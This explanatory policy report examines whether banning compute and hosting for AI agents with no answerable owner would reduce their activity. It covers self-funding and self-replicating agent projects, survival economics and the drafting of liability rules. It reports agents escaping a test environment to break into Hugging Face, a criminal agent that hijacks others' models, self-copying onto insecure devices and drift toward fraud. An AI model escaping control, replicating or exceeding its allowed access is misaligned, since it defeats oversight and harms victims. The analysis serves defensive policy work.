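# Denying computing and hosting to unaffiliated AI agents: how bans work and whether they reduce activity

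## What an unaffiliated AI agent is and what it needs to keep running

An unaffiliated AI agent is an AI program that keeps acting with no identifiable person or organisation answerable for it. A ban on computing or hosting for these agents forbids businesses from supplying the machines they run on. No such ban has a known track record. Designing or judging one has to start with understanding what the agents are and what they need to keep running.

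A chatbot answers a user's messages with a large language model, a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. An AI agent is such a model inside a program that gives it a goal and tools, as Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* explains. The tools might be a web browser, the ability to run code, or passwords for other services. The model picks a step, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats. The computer scientist John Thickstun says in the news agency Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* that the defining feature of agents is that they keep working after the human steps away.

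An unaffiliated agent is an AI agent that keeps running without an identifiable person or organisation answerable for it. An ordinary agent has someone who pays its bills and whom a victim or a court can find. The definition does not depend on how capable the agent is. Even a crude program can qualify if it runs on a server that somebody paid for in advance and then forgot. A far more capable agent does not qualify as long as a company answers for it.

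The word "identifiable" also matters because a business renting out servers may be unable to tell an agent with a hidden operator from one with no operator. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec described a criminal agent designed to take up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. The people who built it meant to profit from it, but they used other people's machines to hide their involvement.

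### Released, abandoned, escaped

Some people may release an agent on purpose to run alone. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect some builders to do this for profit and others as an open-ended experiment, much as Bitcoin began. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presents something close to a working design. One person starts the first copy of a program, which then buys more servers and installs itself on them, guided only by economic settings that each copy inherits. The developers tested the code on a replica of the Bitcoin network and of the server market before any full-scale live use.

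An owner can also abandon an agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes owners who die, lose the cryptographic keys, or belong to an online collective that breaks up because its members lose interest. If the agent holds its own money, it keeps running, and nothing on the blockchain (the shared public ledger that records its payments) shows that the owner is gone. The paper calls such agents "feralized". It is speculative design built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, so it explains how abandonment could happen but is not evidence that it has.

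Agents can also become unaffiliated through carelessness, which is perhaps more likely. The case studies in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) include agents that turned short conversational tasks into permanent changes to the systems they ran on, with no limit on the resources they used. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has shut down. The organisation can still be traced in that scenario, so the agents have an owner on paper, but nobody is monitoring them.

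Escape from a developer's control has had the most attention because of events in July 2026. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they ran code on 41 production workers. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had set up a way to communicate and divided the work among themselves, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

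That was a serious loss of control, but a weak example of an unaffiliated agent, because OpenAI was running the test and had to answer for the damage. To become fully independent of its developer, a leading model would have to copy or recreate its own files and then find hardware able to run them, a hurdle that *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) also points out.

### A model, a machine, money and accounts

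However an agent came to be on its own, it needs the same four things.

An unaffiliated agent needs a model. Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers stored in files. Running those files to get an output is called inference, and an agent needs inference at every turn of its loop. It can buy inference from a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs a model on its own machines and sells access to the outputs, but the provider can close the account. It can instead use an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download and run and no provider can take back. An agent can also steal inference. The one that Symantec found was built to search the internet for other people's exposed models and run on them at the victims' expense.

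An agent needs compute and a host. Compute is processing capacity, mostly on servers and on graphics processors (GPUs), which are chips that handle a model's arithmetic quickly. A host is the business or network that supplies the machines. An agent that buys its inference elsewhere can run on a modest rented server, because the loop itself needs little compute. An agent that runs its own open-weight model doesn't depend on a model provider, but it needs more powerful hardware and so depends more on whoever owns that hardware.

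An unaffiliated agent needs a way to pay for computing and hosting. Banks deal with people and companies, and an agent is neither. A cryptocurrency wallet is easier, because whoever holds the cryptographic key controls the money and no one has to give a name. Many agent projects use stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency. An agent may also spend money a human sponsor has put in its account.

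Finally, an agent needs accounts and, often, a domain (a web address rented from a registrar). Without these it can compute but can hardly sell anything, publish or find customers. They may be the most fragile part of the arrangement. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife), a blog post signed by an agent on a budget of $30 a day, reports that two publishing platforms shut the agent's accounts without giving a reason and a marketplace rejected all its bids. All its income came from one job. The post is the agent's own account and has no outside confirmation, though *OpenLife* (2026), a study of a small group of agents that includes one called sami, describes the same pattern of authentication failures accumulating while budgets fell.

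### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can plan and act online, and obtain and spend the resources it needs to run, without ongoing human involvement. They rank this as the highest of four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks on accounts, compute and money that a sponsor supplies | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
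| 2. Self-funding | Hold money, buy services and earn enough to cover its costs | Shutting down its machine or account, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replicating | Set up copies of itself on new machines and pass on its keys and memory | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Rewrite its own tools and strategies when conditions or platform rules change | No single administrator; it changes tactics in response |

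Below level 3, an agent halts when its host shuts down its machine, no matter how much money it has. From level 3 on, shutting down one machine is no longer enough, because the agent is a line of copies that can survive the loss of any single machine.

The ladder is useful, but it assumes that an agent earns money before it spreads, and an agent running on stolen compute can spread without earning anything. The ladder also measures ability, not ownership, so a level 1 agent can be unaffiliated for as long as its prepaid server lasts, and a level 3 agent can have a well-known owner. Qu and colleagues expect the early versions to be ones that make money for their developer, who shares the agent's wallet or takes a cut of its earnings, and in those cases investigators would have payments to trace.

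In April 2026 Qu and colleagues saw little evidence that agents could support themselves for long, and cited a success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects. Such scores go out of date quickly, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months, according to METR figures cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Doing the work is becoming less of an obstacle, but an agent also has to find a client, keep an account open and get paid, and the test does not measure whether it can.

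### Automaton

In February 2026 Conway Research, a project led by the developer Sigil Wen, published the code of an agent called Automaton. Conway Research's *Automaton* page describes it as the first AI that can pay for itself, copy itself and change over time without human involvement. On first start the program creates a wallet and obtains a key to Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service. It then has to pay for its server and its inference. When its balance drops, it switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can rent another machine, put money in a second wallet and start a "child" agent on that machine.

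The evidence that these agents support themselves is weaker than the claims. *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course* (Nancy, 2026) reported more than 18,000 registered agents within days of the launch, but registration does not show that an agent runs or earns money. In the interview covered by TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen spoke of thousands of agents. He also said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards to keep up, so he was paying at least part of the agents' costs himself. He was vague about which agents made money and how.

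*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post signed by Tiphis, gives a similar impression. Tiphis claims to be an agent that has run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours, with $7.61 of credit left and 371 child agents, all of which have stopped running. The post lists ways to earn money but gives no figure for earnings. Nobody outside the system has confirmed these claims or that an agent wrote the post.

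Automaton's agents also depended on people and companies. Conway Cloud supplied the machines, domains and payment accounting, and it passed requests to the models through its own server, which held the access keys, according to *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, a post on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. These services are closed and much harder to copy than the agent's code, which is available to anyone. The models on offer included Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, cited this dependence in criticizing the project's claims of sovereignty. Each agent has a creator who can inspect its logs and top up its funds. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* argues that this creator may audit the agent but has no duty to intervene, and that oversight weakens as child agents create their own. It also concedes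 that current versions probably lack the capability to do serious harm.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun is older, and researchers have studied it more closely. Marvin Tong and the team of Phala Network, which rents out computing for cryptocurrency, launched it in December 2024 under the rule that only AI may create AI. Each agent issues its own meme coin, a token whose value depends almost entirely on attention, and is supposed to pay for its computing with the proceeds. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent may produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token doesn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent deletes itself. The agents run inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot see into.

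For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months. They collected 17,232 posts by the original agent, traced the tokens on the blockchain and interviewed two core developers. Much of the system worked as designed. Agents issued tokens, posted on the social network X and reproduced when they crossed the threshold. The second generation had two agents, and the next three had six, four and one. By May 2025 only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

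Spore.fun's independence was limited at almost every layer. Phala supplied the computing, and the trading site Pump.fun supplied the market for tokens. X could throttle or suspend the agents' accounts, and it required a verified phone number from accounts that used its developer tools. The income came from human speculators. When trading bots began buying up new tokens at launch and wiped out a generation of agents, the developers wrote patches to save the next ones. The developers also kept a killswitch that could end any agent at will, although the sealed processor itself may have been out of reach. This is hard to reconcile with *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, of which Hu is also an author. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites Spore.fun as proof that self-supporting agents of this kind already exist, on infrastructure that has no kill switch.

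Hu and Fangting write of self-supporting agents that "None of this is hypothetical". That is fair for the earning and breeding, but Spore.fun did not demonstrate that agents can survive without the developers.

### The evidence by late 2026

The published evidence still contains no confirmed case of an agent running for long with nobody behind it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the evidence that agents can replicate on their own as "speculative". The rating rests on two 2025 studies with conflicting results, neither of which showed an agent sustaining itself without human help through a realistic series of challenges, such as acquiring resources and avoiding detection.

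Both studies are old for this field, and newer tests go further. Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* reports that Anthropic found models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) can complete many of the steps needed to copy themselves onto poorly secured devices, and that stronger models completed the full sequence in simplified tests. Simplified tests leave out the people who would try to stop the copying, so they show whether a model can copy itself but provide little evidence about whether the copies would survive.

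The lack of confirmed cases is also limited reassurance, because ownerless agents would be hard to recognise. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a survey of ten cryptocurrency investment projects that advertise AI agents, found that five only gave advice or simulated trades. For the other five, blockchain data could show what an agent did, but not who or what had initiated it. People control some supposedly independent agents, and observers could just as easily mistake an ownerless agent for one that a person controls.

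Qu and colleagues doubt that cloud companies, platforms or governments can rule out unaffiliated agents, since an agent can spread across providers and countries. They write that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". Reducing prevalence may be reason enough for a ban. Automaton and Spore.fun both ran on computing from suppliers that could have turned them away, but neither project shows what its agents would have done next, or whether refusing compute to unaffiliated agents would reduce their activity.

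## Finding which loss would stop an agent

A ban on computing or hosting could stop an agent by making it cost more to run than it earns. If the agent copies itself, the ban could also slow the copying until copies disappear faster than new ones start. Qu and colleagues give a simple condition for each case. Nobody has checked either condition against agents operating outside the lab, but putting numbers into them gives a rough idea of what a ban would have to restrict, and by how much.

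### Whether an agent pays its way

An agent funds itself when its expected revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, at least covers its running costs:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

Tools are outside services the agent pays to use. Transaction fees are the cost of moving cryptocurrency. The cost of failed attempts is the money the agent wastes on work it has to repeat or abandon.

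An illustrative agent earns $30 a day and spends $25. The table lists how much each item could change, with the others held constant, before the $5 surplus disappeared.

| Item | Dollars a day | Level at which the surplus is zero | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30 | 25 | −17% |
| Inference | 12 | 17 | +42% |
| Hosting | 5 | 10 | +100% |
| Failed attempts | 4 | 9 | +125% |
| Tools | 3 | 8 | +167% |
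| Transaction fees | 1 | 6 | +500% |

A ban would have to more than double the price of hosting to stop this agent by price alone. A much smaller percentage fall in revenue would also stop it. Both results depend on the agent's small surplus and on hosting being only a fifth of its costs. If the agent earned $60 a day, the price of hosting could rise eightfold before the agent lost money.

The other items would probably change too. An agent that applies to several hosts, loses a deposit or has to set itself up again pays for failed attempts. If hosting rose to $8 and failed attempts to $6, the surplus would disappear even though neither cost had doubled.

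Savings also matter, because the condition only describes an average. If hosting tripled to $15, the agent would lose $5 a day, and a $500 reserve would last 100 days. The original Spore.fun agent held about $114,000, which would pay $25 a day for more than 12 years with no income. An agent without savings can stop after one bad week even if it is profitable on average. So a ban that works only by raising prices would take a long time to stop an agent with savings. A ban that left the agent with no host at any price would stop it regardless of its savings, but every available host would have to refuse it.

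### Whether a family of copies lasts

For agents that replicate, Qu and colleagues compare the rate at which new copies start with the rate at which others shut copies down. The family persists when the start rate is higher. If both rates stay constant, the number of copies after *t* days is:

copies after *t* days = copies at the start × e^((start rate − loss rate) × *t*)

Suppose an agent has 100 copies, with a daily start rate of 10% and a daily loss rate of 5%. The number of copies doubles roughly every two weeks and reaches about 448 after 30 days. If the start rate is 4% instead, about 74 remain after 30 days.

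Only the difference between the rates matters, so raising the loss rate from 5% to 11% would also leave 74 copies. Hosts can therefore help by turning away new copies or by finding the ones they already have, but the number falls only if the loss rate exceeds the start rate. Cutting the start rate from 10% to 6% leaves about 135 copies after 30 days, and the number is still rising. Even a shrinking family can take a long time to disappear. At a net loss of 1% a day, 100 copies need about 15 months to fall to one. If a ban prevented every new start but hosts shut down existing copies no faster than before, about 22 would still be running after 30 days.

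The two conditions are linked if agents pay for new copies out of their surplus. Suppose a copy costs $50 to set up. An agent with a surplus of $5 a day can buy one every ten days, which is a start rate of 10% a day. If hosting rises from $5 to $8 a day, the surplus falls to $2 and the start rate to 4%. Every agent is still profitable, but the family shrinks. In this example, a rise of just over 50% in the price of hosting ends the growth, while bankrupting a single agent takes a rise of more than 100%. The lower threshold favors a ban, but it no longer holds if the agents draw on savings or a sponsor, or run their copies on stolen machines.

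The assumption of constant rates is the weakest part of the calculation. For 448 copies to earn $30 a day each, customers would have to pay them a total of $13,440 a day, and copies with the same skills would compete for the same work. Growth would probably slow even without a ban. Spore.fun's generations grew at first and then dwindled. Losses are also likely to involve many copies at once. If half of the copies rent from the same host, one decision by that host can remove them all, and at the original rates the survivors would need about two weeks to make up the loss.

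### Model, host, payment and income

A regulator could press on any of the four things that keep an agent going, with different effects.

| Loss | Immediate effect | What could keep the agent going |
|---|---|---|
| A model provider closes its account | The agent cannot choose its next step with that model | Another provider or an open-weight model |
| A host shuts down its machine | The program stops, whatever its balance | A copy on another machine, or a person who restarts it |
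| Suppliers refuse its payments | None until prepaid credit runs out | A supplier that accepts cryptocurrency, or a person who pays |
| Customers and platforms turn it away | None until savings run out | Savings, a sponsor or another way to earn |

When a model provider closes an agent's account, the agent's program keeps running and can try a different model if its builder prepared it to. When a host shuts down an agent that has no copies, nothing is left running to look for another machine, so the host has the most power to stop such an agent. If the agent is one of a family of copies, a shutdown by one host only adds to the rate at which copies are lost.

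Payment is harder to cut off directly. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level. Hu and Fangting describe agents that generate their keys inside a sealed processor, where even the person who deployed the agent cannot extract them, so a court could order that person to hand over the money and get nothing. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law should allow an agent's funds to be frozen or seized, but with keys like these, a freeze would have to work through the companies that issue, exchange or accept the tokens. Some sellers of inference, such as OpenRouter, already take cryptocurrency, and payment systems such as x402 could let software pay without a person approving each purchase. Raising transaction fees would achieve little, since the agent in the example could absorb a sixfold increase. Pressure on payment therefore depends on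 whether suppliers accept the money, and the most important suppliers are again the hosts and model providers.

### How open-weight models shift the weight to hosts

A company that keeps a model on its own machines can withdraw it from everyone. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and later restored access. Any agent that relied on those models had to wait or switch to another model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so model providers can deny an agent the best models but can't leave it with no model at all.

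Open-weight models are also cheap to use. Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about a dollar an hour for MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model released in early 2026. At that price, the $12 a day in the example buys 12 hours of work. Running around the clock would cost $24, and the agent would lose $7 a day. In June 2026, the firm Artificial Analysis tested models on office projects built from thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The cost per task ranged from about $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, another open-weight model, to more than $31 for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

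Metered prices like these let an agent pay only for what it uses. An agent that rents a whole GPU server to run the files itself also pays for idle hours, so its costs are probably higher unless it keeps the machine busy. Several copies could split the cost of one server, but they would all stop if the host shut it down.

An agent that runs its own model is also more exposed to price rises, because the same host now supplies both hosting and inference. If the costs in the example stayed the same, $17 of the $25 would go to that host, and a price rise of about 30% would eliminate the surplus, compared with 100% when the host supplied only a small server. A ban on hosting therefore has more effect on agents that run their own models. However, a ban that covered only server rental would miss the many companies that run open-weight models on their own machines and sell the outputs.

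### What agents can earn

Losing the best models would hurt an agent mainly by reducing its income. The most useful evidence on earning power comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis, each with the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

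*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best result by July 2026 was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the model of that name, released in November 2026, against 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An agent that lost access to Fable 5.2 and switched to either of the others would succeed about half as often. If its revenue fell in proportion, it would lose far more than the 17% that the agent in the example can afford, although a cheaper model would offset some of the loss.

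Better models account for only part of the increase. The Center for AI Safety also gave the agents more resources for the July tests: a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, a GPU where the task needed one, and a second agent that criticised each draft. An unaffiliated agent would have to pay for all of this.

Whether an agent makes money depends on what it spends on failed attempts as well as on its success rate. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 per project for most models and at $150 for Fable 5. An agent that spends $150 on each attempt at a $200 project has to succeed three times in four to cover its costs, while one that spends $50 has to succeed one time in four. With a success rate of 41.3%, an agent would make money at $50 an attempt and lose money at $150. Many attempts cost less than the cap, but project fees may also fall,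 since Qu and colleagues expect cheap agents to push down what freelancers can charge. If the same project paid $100, an agent spending $50 an attempt would need to succeed half the time. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2, so a cheap open-weight model may be the better choice for an agent that has to cover its costs from its earnings.

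A score on the index does not show that an agent could earn a steady income, because the test supplies the agent with work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine marketing, and projects that needed interaction with a human. The people who supplied the projects had verified accounts on the freelance marketplace Upwork and an average of 89 earlier jobs there. A new agent has no such record, and it may fail the identity check before anyone looks at its work.

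The growing length of tasks that agents can complete is a poor basis for forecasting this income. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the index did not fall as the tasks took humans longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

Results are similarly mixed on tests that resemble a job. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), models attempted tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, and the two best models averaged 65% on the scoring criteria. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. An agent that has to pay its own bills earns nothing from partly correct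 work if the client rejects it.

There are few direct records of what agents earn on their own. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, close to the revenue in the example, but one good week is weak evidence of later earnings. The agent that blogged about its 79 days on a budget averaged 63 cents a day. According to Qu and colleagues, most agents that hold their own wallets rely on issuing meme coins, so a change in one platform's rules could reduce their income.

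This evidence suggests that most unaffiliated agents would probably fail today because they couldn't earn enough income, even without a ban. But making lawful income even harder to earn may push some agents toward spam or fraud, since an agent that adjusts its tactics to whatever brings in money may find that these pay better than honest work. Qu and colleagues think this could happen even to agents launched for harmless purposes.

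### Shops, banks and airlines that refuse agents

In 2026 many businesses began turning agents away for their own reasons. Users of Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and an agent called Instinct found that tasks no longer worked on sites such as Cars.com and Amtrak, according to Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge. Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licence. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed that they block agents from customers' accounts. Infobae also lists Delta Air Lines as preventing agents from booking flights, but Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Delta said it had no integration for such bookings and did not confirm that it blocks particular agents.

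Companies object to agents for different reasons. JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, objected to agents that log in with a customer's password and move money, which he called insecure. Amazon told Meta that Muse's continued access broke its site policies, while critics of Amazon point to advertising, which agents never look at, as a motive. Sites can also block agents by accident. Walmart has an agreement with Meta to let Muse shop on its site, but its checks that visitors are human still interrupted the agent. Since September 15, the web infrastructure company Cloudflare has by default blocked agents from pages with advertising on new domains that use its service, though owners can change the setting.

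All of these agents acted for a customer and had the backing of a large company. Meta could sign agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, and it argued that a business that rejects a personal agent is rejecting the customer who sent it. An unaffiliated agent cannot make that argument and has nobody to negotiate for it, so it will probably be refused more often than Muse was. The effect on its income is less certain. Shops, banks and airlines are mostly places where agents spend other people's money. Losing access to them makes an agent less useful as a hired assistant, but it can still sell text or code, or trade tokens. Access to freelance marketplaces and publishing platforms matters more for its income.

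Blocking also works only when a site recognises the agent, and a dispute over recognition led to the main court case so far. Perplexity, an AI search company, sells a browser called Comet with an agent that can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon alleges that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon sued in November 2025 and that a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site in March 2026.

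On August 4, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, overturned that order. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under the federal computer-hacking law because the users who direct Perplexity's agent, not Perplexity itself, were accessing Amazon. The court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon has since filed an amended lawsuit, and the case continues.

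According to the subtitle of *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), no statute lets retailers bar agent traffic. That goes further than the decision, which concerned a temporary order under computer-access laws. Sites also kept blocking agents by technical means, and Amazon was still keeping Muse out in October. The reasoning that helped Perplexity would not obviously protect an unaffiliated agent, since no user is directing it. But Amazon had a company to sue, while a website has no one to sue if nobody is responsible for the agent. It must then rely on its own defences, or on the businesses that supply the agent's model and machine.

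## Deciding whom the ban covers and who must obey it

When nobody is responsible for an agent, the law can only regulate the businesses that supply it. The drafter of a ban has to specify which agents those businesses must refuse, which services and suppliers the duty covers, what a supplier has to know before it is liable, and how large the penalty is. No published law or bill appears to forbid hosting an agent on the grounds that it has no owner, so drafters have to borrow from rules written for other purposes.

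### Which agents

An interview in the Harvard Gazette (2026) compares AI agents to canines, which range from Pomeranians to wolves. Someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner. A ban on unaffiliated agents covers the wolves, which have no owner. But a host sees only an account, a payment and a running machine, so it cannot directly see which kind of agent it is hosting.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that the term "agent" has no legal definition and that people use it for different kinds of software. A broad definition would cover trading bots and backup scripts, while a narrow one that named large language models could be out of date in a few years. A host usually can't tell what kind of program a customer is running, so whom a ban covers depends mostly on how it defines "unaffiliated".

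Requiring an answerable person would be a better test of affiliation than requiring a name on the account, which is the weakest test, or a legal owner, which is slightly stronger. Both of those let through agents that nobody really answers for. An answerable person would be a living human, or an organisation acting through a named human, whom the supplier has identified and who has accepted responsibility for the agent, replies when contacted, and can have the agent shut down. The ban would then cover software that has no answerable person and that uses a trained model to choose and carry out its own actions without a person approving each step.

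| Case | Name on the account | Legal owner | Answerable person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid nominee with no control over the agent | Allowed | Unclear | Refused |
| Shell company with no active human | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Owner has died | Allowed | Allowed, through the estate | Refused unless an heir takes over |
| Hobbyist's forgotten agent | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the hobbyist replies |

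A nominee is someone who lends a name to an account, usually for money. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed identity checks that would address nominees by making cloud providers identify the "beneficial owner" of every account, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That helps when a nominee is hiding a person. When the nominee fronts for an agent accountable to nobody, there is no beneficial owner to find, and a ban would have to make the lack of one a reason to refuse the account. But if the nominee accepts liability and can close the account, victims have somebody to sue, and the agent is no longer unaffiliated even if the nominee never checks on it.

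A shell company passes both weaker tests because it is a legal person with a registered name. A Missouri House bill, HB 1746, would close part of this gap by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager. Any assets associated with an AI system would have to belong to a responsible human or a legally recognised organisation. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) describes a similar bill in Ohio. But a shell company is itself a legally recognised organisation, so a host would still need the name of a human behind it.

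When an owner dies, the agent normally passes to the estate, whose executor may not know that it exists. The blockchain won't show the death, as Hu and Fangting observed, and the host will notice only that someone has stopped replying. A grace period of perhaps 90 days would give an heir time to take over. Shutting the agent down immediately could also destroy the heirs' property if the only key to the agent's wallet is on the machine.

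The forgotten agent is the easiest case if the host knows who the hobbyist is. A reminder that requires a reply would resolve most of these cases, and the host could suspend the server if several reminders went unanswered. If the hobbyist gave no real details, the agent is in practice unaffiliated.

All four cases are harder when agents copy themselves. Automaton's agents can rent machines for their copies, and a creator who accepted responsibility for the first agent may not know about the fifth. The ban should therefore require someone to be answerable for each account, not just for the original agent.

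This test depends on what a supplier can verify, so it would also exclude agents whose operators are hiding. That suits a ban aimed partly at criminals, and the supplier wouldn't have to work out whether an agent has a hidden operator or none at all. But some harmless people would also lose their hosting, such as a dissident who has good reason to stay anonymous.

Some lawmakers have instead tried to stop an agent's owner or developer from escaping liability. The Ohio General Assembly bill would void any attempt to hold an AI system itself liable and keep responsibility with owners and developers. California's Assembly Bill 316 limits the defences available in AI liability cases (Scarcella and Merken, 2026, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*). These rules help only victims who can find someone to sue.

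### Which services and which suppliers

A ban could cover rented machines, access to models, domains and payment. The 2024 proposal covered only "infrastructure as a service", which Akin describes as processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. Rented servers and GPUs clearly qualify, as does resold capacity. A company that sells only a model's outputs probably falls outside the definition because its customers cannot install software, and so does a registrar that sells only domain names.

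The same problem has come up with the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on foreigners' use of American technology through the cloud. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and recommends expanding the definition. A ban on unaffiliated agents would have a serious gap if it left out model access, because an agent that buys its inference can easily replace the small server it runs on.

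The case for covering domain registrars and payment companies is weaker, because losing a domain or a payment account does not directly stop an agent. Requiring registrars to screen every domain buyer would burden millions of customers for a modest effect, so it may be enough to make registrars and payment companies act when a regulator identifies a particular agent.

The next choice is whether to exempt small suppliers. The i2Coalition, which represents hosts, data centres, registries and registrars, told the Commerce Department in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses. Identity checks cost these businesses more per customer than they cost large companies. But an unaffiliated agent needs so little computing that even the smallest host can supply it, so exempting small suppliers would leave it with plenty of options.

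Bills aimed at AI companies can set high thresholds because their targets are large. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House after the Hugging Face breach, covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system whose development took more than $100 million of computing, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The 2024 proposal has a more useful model for hosts, in which a provider of any size could get an exemption from the identity rules by running an abuse-deterrence programme that met the government's standards, including a way to detect and respond to warning signs.

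### What a supplier has to know, and what it risks

A host's guilt depends on whether its customer is an AI agent and whether anyone is responsible for that agent. A host that never asks may not know either fact. If the ban required actual knowledge, a host would be safest not asking.

The 2024 proposal accounts for this in its duty to report certain AI training. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" there includes awareness of a high probability, which the government can infer from wilful blindness. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, goes further for some defendants. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would punish operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly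 causes hacking damage. It would also make developers liable if they neglected reasonable safeguards and knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack. An unaffiliated agent has no operator, so in practice only its developer could be held liable.

A "reason to know" standard would suit hosts better than one requiring actual knowledge. A host could have reason to know if a customer's contact details don't work, the customer cannot name a responsible human, or a victim complains. The standard has to be precise, however. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis" without making clear whose state of mind counts. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reads it as requiring at least negligence about the fact that someone is using the item remotely. The bill also preserves the higher standard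 for criminal liability.

A hosting ban could split liability in a similar way. A host that skipped the identity check would face a civil fine, whatever it knew. Criminal penalties would apply only to a host that knew no person was answerable for an agent and kept serving it. A host that checked properly but was deceived by a false identity would not be liable until it had reason to doubt the customer.

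A fine need not be enormous to deter a host. The agent in the earlier example pays $5 a day for hosting, or $1,825 a year. If a host had a 1% chance each year of a $200,000 fine for serving it, the expected cost would be $2,000, more than the revenue from that customer. Over-refusal is the greater danger, because small customers are worth so little that a host facing heavy fines might drop anyone who looked doubtful. The AI Kill Switch Act allows penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents*. That limit might suit a company with revenue of $500 million, but a fine that large would ruin a small host. Fines in proportion to revenue, with a warning first, would do less damage to ordinary customers.
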